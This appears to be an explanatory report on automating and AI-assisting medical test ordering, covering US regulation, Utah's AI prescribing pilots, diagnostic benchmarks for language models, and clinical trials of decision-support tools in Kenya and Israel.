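A reflex blood test spares the patient another blood draw because the laboratory uses a sample it already has. In 2020, the Dundee laboratory shortened a waiting list this way by running the ELF test on frozen samples from 602 people who were waiting for a specialist to assess possible fibrosis. About 41 percent scored below the threshold for referral, and the clinic removed them from the list with a letter that let them rejoin if they wished.

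Most other tests need the patient's cooperation. Hospital patients completed about 87 percent of the default orders for hepatitis C screening because they were in bed when staff came to take blood. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier trial in primary care, where placing orders in bulk and letting patients opt out raised screening from 19.2 to 43.1 percent, which still left more than half the patients unscreened. Automatic orders for colonoscopies would have the same problem, and a colonoscopy is much less pleasant than a blood test.

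Patients also have to consent, which for a scan or biopsy means discussing what the test involves and what it might find. Even a blood test can reveal an infection that a patient would have wanted to discuss first. The hepatitis order listed the patient's refusal as a reason to untick the box, but a clinician in a hurry could leave it ticked without asking the patient.

Ordering tests automatically amounts to accepting every recommendation, so the case for it also depends on the risks involved. It can be sensible for a cheap blood test that might reveal a serious disease, because letting clinicians override the recommendation can do more harm than good even if their overrides are fairly accurate. A clinician's review is more likely to be worth keeping for a biopsy, since an unneeded one can injure the patient.

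Developers have made similar distinctions between tests. Singh and colleagues consider frequent false positives unacceptable for X-rays, because of the radiation, and for abdominal ultrasound, because the scans are expensive and take specialists' time. In Dundee, the software orders blood tests freely but only recommends scans. Its developers found that 30.6 percent of people over 40 with both a raised alkaline phosphatase and a high platelet count had cancer, ten times the threshold for investigation in British guidance. When the software finds this combination, it advises the GP to consider cancer and request suitable tests, such as a CT scan. This advice contributed to 18 cancer diagnoses in its first nine months.

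### Device rules and the authority to order

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains how it interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as an ECG tracing.
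2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

Many systems that advise on tests can meet these conditions. Examples in the guidance include a reminder that a diabetic patient is due an HbA1c test, an alert about a redundant order, and a ranked list of diagnostic tests based on a patient's symptoms. Software that reads ECGs, such as the program in the EAGLE trial, is a device. So is software that advises patients directly, and so is software that supports urgent decisions, because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. Makers may need the agency's clearance or approval before they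 sell a device.

Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how the FDA relaxed its position on software that offers only one recommendation, starting with the version of the guidance issued on 6 January. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This matters for reminders, which usually recommend a single test.

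The guidance gives no example of a program that places orders by itself. Such a program would have difficulty qualifying for the exemption, because the professional would have no recommendation to review before the program placed the order. It is less clear how the agency would treat a fixed rule that clinicians can read in advance. The guidance is not legally binding.

Separate federal rules, under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, govern who can request a test. A laboratory needs a request from an authorised person, meaning someone whom state law allows to order tests or receive results. The older arrangements meet this requirement because a person is responsible for each order. A clinician signs the default order, a standing order follows a protocol that a clinician has approved, and a clinician who requests a panel with a known reflex rule also requests the tests that may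 follow. A predictive model has no authority to order tests, so a hospital would probably have to treat the model's orders as a kind of standing order, if state law allowed that.

Recent commercial products still require a clinician's approval. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* reports that Oracle's software now listens to appointments and drafts orders for laboratory tests and scans, which a physician reviews and approves. In a June 2026 discussion published by CAP TODAY, the pathologist Gaurav Sharma described a pilot by Epic, a large supplier of health record software, in which AI would review a patient's chart and point out patterns that clinicians might miss. Sharma welcomed help with missing tests but said that automatic ordering "is what we want to avoid".

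Utah has gone furthest in letting AI act without a clinician, though for prescription renewals rather than tests. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the resulting agreement with Doctronic, whose software can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. A renewal resembles a reflex test because a clinician has already made the original decision.

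In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they could eventually operate without human review. The pilots cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The acne pilot goes beyond renewals because the software would choose a treatment that no clinician had already prescribed. A similar agreement could in principle cover test orders, but federal requirements for devices and laboratories would still apply because a state can adjust only its own rules.

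## Do large language models choose tests well, and do clinicians follow them?

In simulated cases, large language models find the right diagnosis more often than generalist physicians, but they tend to order more tests than they need. In Kenyan clinics, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the most serious warnings from one language model, and a randomised trial there found no clear benefit to patients.

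Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, cite estimates that two-thirds of American physicians use large language models in some way and that one in five routinely consult them for a second opinion. The two-thirds figure partly reflects programs that write visit notes. Hadar (2026), in *First Interpret It Yourselves, Then Turn to AI*, puts the share of American doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis at about half.

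After Israel's Health Ministry restricted AI tools in hospitals, physicians said their colleagues had switched to using them on personal devices (Hadar, 2026, *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*). A hospital can't count how often its doctors follow advice they get on their own phones, so research on adherence mostly covers tools that hospitals and clinics have installed.

### A benchmark with a price on every test

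Many evaluations of medical language models supply the whole case at once and ask for a diagnosis, which shows little about how well a model decides what to find out next. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft built a benchmark for this skill by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations.

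Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. One case describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat, and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antibiotics have not relieved her symptoms. The participant, a language model or a physician, can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the participant requests it. It refuses vague requests, so participants must name a specific test, such as a complete blood count. If the published case lacks a test result, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one. The researchers originally programmed it to reply "Not Available", but that gave participants a hint that they were on the wrong track.

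Unlike the INTERNIST-I evaluation, the benchmark can answer any specific request. But the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and might reveal it, so physicians checked 508 of its responses. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate but judged that none revealed the diagnosis.

Each round of questions costs $300, the assumed price of a visit to a physician. Test prices come mainly from a large American health system's 2023 price list. Another language model grades the final diagnosis and accepts it if it is close enough to the true one that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

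| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's orchestrator with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Microsoft's orchestrator with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several orchestrator panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate of the models tested on their own, but its workups also cost the most. The orchestrator on a budget matched its accuracy for about 70 percent less. Nori and colleagues observed that o3 ordered tests that were reasonable given the possible diagnoses, rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most for their price.

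### How the orchestrator chooses

Microsoft's orchestrator is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. A "challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A "steward" argues for cheaper alternatives and can veto expensive tests that are unlikely to help. The fifth checks that the panel's work is consistent and its test names are valid.

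The panel then agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis. The budgeted version also estimates the price of the proposed tests and the total so far, and the panel can cancel tests in response.

One case concerned a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test for toxic alcohols confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

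Like CuriosiTree, the orchestrator weighs how well a test separates the possible diagnoses against its price, without estimating whether the result would improve treatment. The benchmark also leaves out a test's risk and discomfort, so a cheap but painful test looks better than it should.

Training can also improve a model's choices. *MedAction* (2026) compares language models on 100 hard simulated cases. A mid-sized model diagnosed 46 percent correctly at an average test cost of $841. A version trained for this kind of step-by-step investigation diagnosed 70 percent correctly at $1,011. The trained model's tests cost less than the original's through the first four rounds, but more overall because it tended to continue for longer, while the original often stopped too soon.

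Large language models may often stop investigating too soon. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) cites research in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged. It also cites other research in which models often committed strongly to one answer even when a case was ambiguous.

### Are physicians really four times worse?

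The physicians' 20 percent score is a poor estimate of how often they would solve such cases in practice. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, but many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. The researchers also told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because they could have found the published cases there.

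The physicians had no time limit but spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each case. The hospital clinicians in the INTERNIST-I evaluation made 65 percent of the major diagnoses. The cases were different, but the gap in accuracy between the two groups suggests how much colleagues, specialists and time can help.

There is less reason to discount the models' scores. The table gives their scores on all 304 cases, but the physicians attempted only the 56 most recent, and the models tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the recent cases were published after the models' training data ended, so memorization of the published answers cannot explain the result. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

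The benchmark is weaker evidence about ordinary patients because every patient in it has a disease notable enough to publish. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the orchestrator would diagnose disease in a healthy person. The gatekeeper also keeps the results it invents consistent with the rest of the case, so an unneeded test costs money but should rarely mislead, whereas in a real clinic it could produce a false positive.

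### Extra tests and missing tests

TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* that compared models with physicians on more ordinary visits. Researchers gave 20 general-purpose language models the notes from 200 outpatient and emergency visits, asked for a care plan, and priced each plan at Medicare rates. The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians'.

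Tests accounted for about half of the difference, at $176 per visit for the models and $71 for the physicians. The physicians ordered no tests in about two-thirds of visits, and much of the extra testing came from those visits. The AI plans added tests to 45 to 79 percent of them, depending on the model. Common additions included blood counts, thyroid tests, cholesterol tests and HbA1c. Instructing the models to avoid spending money reduced the cost but did not eliminate the excess.

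Not all the extra tests were wasteful. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had left out. The models worked only from notes, whereas the physicians had seen the patients and may have had unrecorded reasons for not testing. The extra tests would add costs only if someone ordered them, but the researchers warned that patients could get all of them if hospitals used such systems without a clinician to decide what to order.

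Another 2026 study seems to point the other way. *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026) describes Israeli research in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4 percent of cases, with errors concentrated on questions where doctors also disagree. *AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses* (Yesil, 2026), apparently describing the same study, reports that the scenarios came from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that patients seldom need. Thyroid ultrasound was the main source of inappropriate recommendations.

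The two results are compatible because the studies set different tasks. Choosing Wisely recommendations are widely published, so a model's training data probably includes them, and the model can recognise a scenario built around one. An open request for a care plan has no such cue. A model may correctly identify a particular scan as wasteful and still add a routine blood panel that no Choosing Wisely recommendation covers. The cost study is closer to how a clinician would use a model, so it better indicates how much testing the advice would encourage.

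Models can also leave out important tests. Wu and colleagues evaluated 31 models on 100 real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, they listed possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249. Specialists and other physicians rated how much harm a clinician would cause by wrongly taking or omitting each action.

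The best model made a potentially severe error in about 9 percent of cases, and the worst in 22 percent. Omissions made up 76.6 percent of the severe errors, but only 50.2 percent of all harmful errors. These severe omissions included drugs, referrals and advice to the patient as well as tests. Part of this imbalance comes from the cases themselves, because omissions also made up 64 percent of severe errors when the researchers picked actions at random. The best models outperformed the rest mainly by leaving out fewer important tests and follow-up steps.

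Ten internal medicine physicians tried a sample of the cases with their usual reference sources but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than they did on safety. The average model was also more likely than the physicians to include every important action.

Simply making models more cautious about ordering tests would therefore be a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that the safest models fell between the most and least restrained. When they changed the instructions so that GPT-5, a restrained model, recommended more, its advice became safer. The same kind of change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less restrained, give more harmful advice.

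These experts rated only medical harm, not cost, so an unnecessary but harmless blood test would hardly have affected a model's safety score. A model can therefore order too many routine tests and still miss an important one, much as clinicians did at the yearly check-ups that Ganguli and colleagues studied.

### AI Consult's green, yellow and red

The largest clinical studies come from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its software, AI Consult, comments on the patient's history, diagnosis and treatment as well as on tests.

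*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. In the first version, introduced in 2024, clinicians had to click a button for advice, which they did in about 60 percent of visits. Since January 2025, the software has run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the notes, the tests or the diagnosis, it sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

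Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and triggers a soft stop.

Penda's instructions to GPT-4o define each colour in words, without numerical cut-offs, and give examples for each part of the visit. Penda's staff adjusted the instructions after watching clinicians use the software. They made missing vital signs a red, because a clinician needs those to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also produced reds at first, but there were so many that clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to act on them all, so the staff made that threshold more lenient. They also stopped the software from asking for tests that the clinics could not perform.

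In early testing, a small design fault could cause repeated alerts. Closing a red alert counted as leaving a field, which triggered another check and often another red alert about unfinished notes. The team fixed this before launch to avoid alert fatigue.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. For the others, it ran in shadow mode, which recorded the advice but did not display it. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians could see the advice rated the records of 5,666 visits.

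| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

Testing errors, which include both missing and unneeded tests, fell the least. Judging from the figures, they fell from about 35 to 31 percent of visits. The relative reduction had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.0 to 18.8 percent, and the evidence was weaker after adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients.

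The colours were also a poor guide to errors in testing. When the software's final colour for the diagnosis was red, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of visits, compared with 21 percent when it was green. For tests, they found errors in 29 percent of visits that ended in red and 31 percent of those that ended in green. AI Consult may have been worse at judging tests than diagnoses. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained a testing error, which would obscure any pattern, but they disagreed at least as much about diagnoses, where the colours did match their ratings.

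Clinicians began following the advice more often only after Penda encouraged them to. In the first month, about 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the software, and showed clinicians how their own rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. That rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the software and stayed at 40 percent among the others.

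Among clinicians with the software, the share of visits in which the first check of any field was red also fell from 45 to 35 percent. This suggests that they learned from the alerts, which an adherence rate would not measure.

The study has two important weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated only written records, and AI Consult encourages fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

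### The randomised trial's two answers

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested whether AI Consult improves patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

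Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). Yet after adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions if the two groups saw their patients in different places. The following example is invented, but its totals are close to those of the trial:

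| | Failures with the software | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The software does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

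Penda's groups were similarly uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. The uneven groups are probably why the two results differ, although the paper does not report failure rates for each clinic. Differences between individual clinicians could also have contributed.

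The adjusted figure, which is the better estimate, corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, since the language model cost only 4 cents per patient. If it prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, that would be $8 per failure prevented, not counting the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

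The trial may have missed a benefit for several reasons. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the alerts. The trial also added no incentives to use the software, whereas coaching had clearly mattered in the earlier study. And most short illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does.

The trial reported little about tests. Among patients whom clinicians classified as at risk of diabetes, 5.1 percent had a diabetes test with AI Consult and 5.8 percent without it. Among patients who received malaria drugs, 26 of 30 had a malaria test with AI Consult and 23 of 29 without it. Both differences could be due to chance. A better trial of the test advice would count the tests the software recommended and how many of them patients completed. Shadow mode would make this fairly easy, because it can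 record which tests the software would have recommended for the comparison group.

### What the experts meant by "unjustified"

Agweyu and colleagues also asked a panel of Kenyan family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 91.8 percent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent.

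The panel judged 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. This sounds as if clinicians were usually making bad medical decisions, but the question was narrower. For each alert, the panel decided whether the clinician was justified in following the advice to the extent that he or she did. The paper does not give criteria for "justified", but its counts show how the panel applied the word:

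| How far the clinician followed the advice | Decisions | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 195 | 180 (92%) | 15 (8%) |
| Partly | 573 | 86 (15%) | 487 (85%) |
| Not at all | 232 | 18 (8%) | 214 (92%) |

Two-thirds of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. The panel seems to have expected clinicians to follow all of it unless they had a good reason not to. That is a demanding standard if an alert contains several suggestions, since a clinician might reasonably act on only the urgent one. The panel also knew what the software had advised, and may have found its reasoning more persuasive than a busy clinician with a patient in the room did.

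Still, the panel judged only 8 percent of complete refusals justified, a much lower share than in most reviews of drug alerts. If the panel was even roughly right, clinicians were rejecting a lot of good advice. Most of these refusals probably did little harm in the short term, because treatment failed for only about 2 percent of patients in the trial.

An earlier review of AI Consult also found the opposite problem, with harmful advice appearing in clinicians' final notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to request the advice. The guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent. The review also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these (58 percent) appeared in the final notes. Clinicians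 therefore seem to have rejected harmful advice no more often than other advice. Some may have planned the same harmful step before seeing the advice, so automation bias may not account for all 67.

Clinicians elsewhere have been more willing to change their plans. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. The feedback covered the whole care plan, and the researchers used laboratory tests to check the plans against patients' actual conditions.

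### Accurate advice that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED is a system built on several language models for the emergency department of Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. It analyses patients' data in real time to identify cases that doctors might miss, according to *From Stroke Mimics to Suspected Abuse* (Hadar, 2026). Like AI Consult, it appears to give broad advice. A trial registration on the website Syfrah, probably for the same system, describes recommendations about diagnosis and treatment but does not mention tests separately.

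*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Because the sample was small, the true share of inappropriate outputs could be as high as about 5 percent.

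Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68 to 30 percent over the four weeks. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but chance could explain the difference. The researchers detected no harm to patients, though a trial of this size would probably miss rare harms.

The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED also fell by 28 percent with each hour of a shift. If a doctor had a 70 percent chance of using it at the start of a shift, that chance would fall to about 39 percent after four hours and 14 percent after eight. Yesil blames tiredness for the decline in use. Tiredness could explain the decline within a shift, but not the one over four weeks, unless shifts also became longer or busier. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the advice, though correct, seldom told them anything new.

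The reviewers rated whether the advice was sound, but a busy doctor also has to decide whether it is worth opening. Doctors had about three times the odds of using SHAKED for radiology consultations, which suggests they still found it worth the effort for some decisions.

The system also worked only if doctors chose to open it, as did the early consultation programs. The first version of Penda's AI Consult had the same problem, so Penda made the software run automatically. The software then checked every visit, but it took months of adjusting thresholds and coaching clinicians before they acted on more of the alerts.
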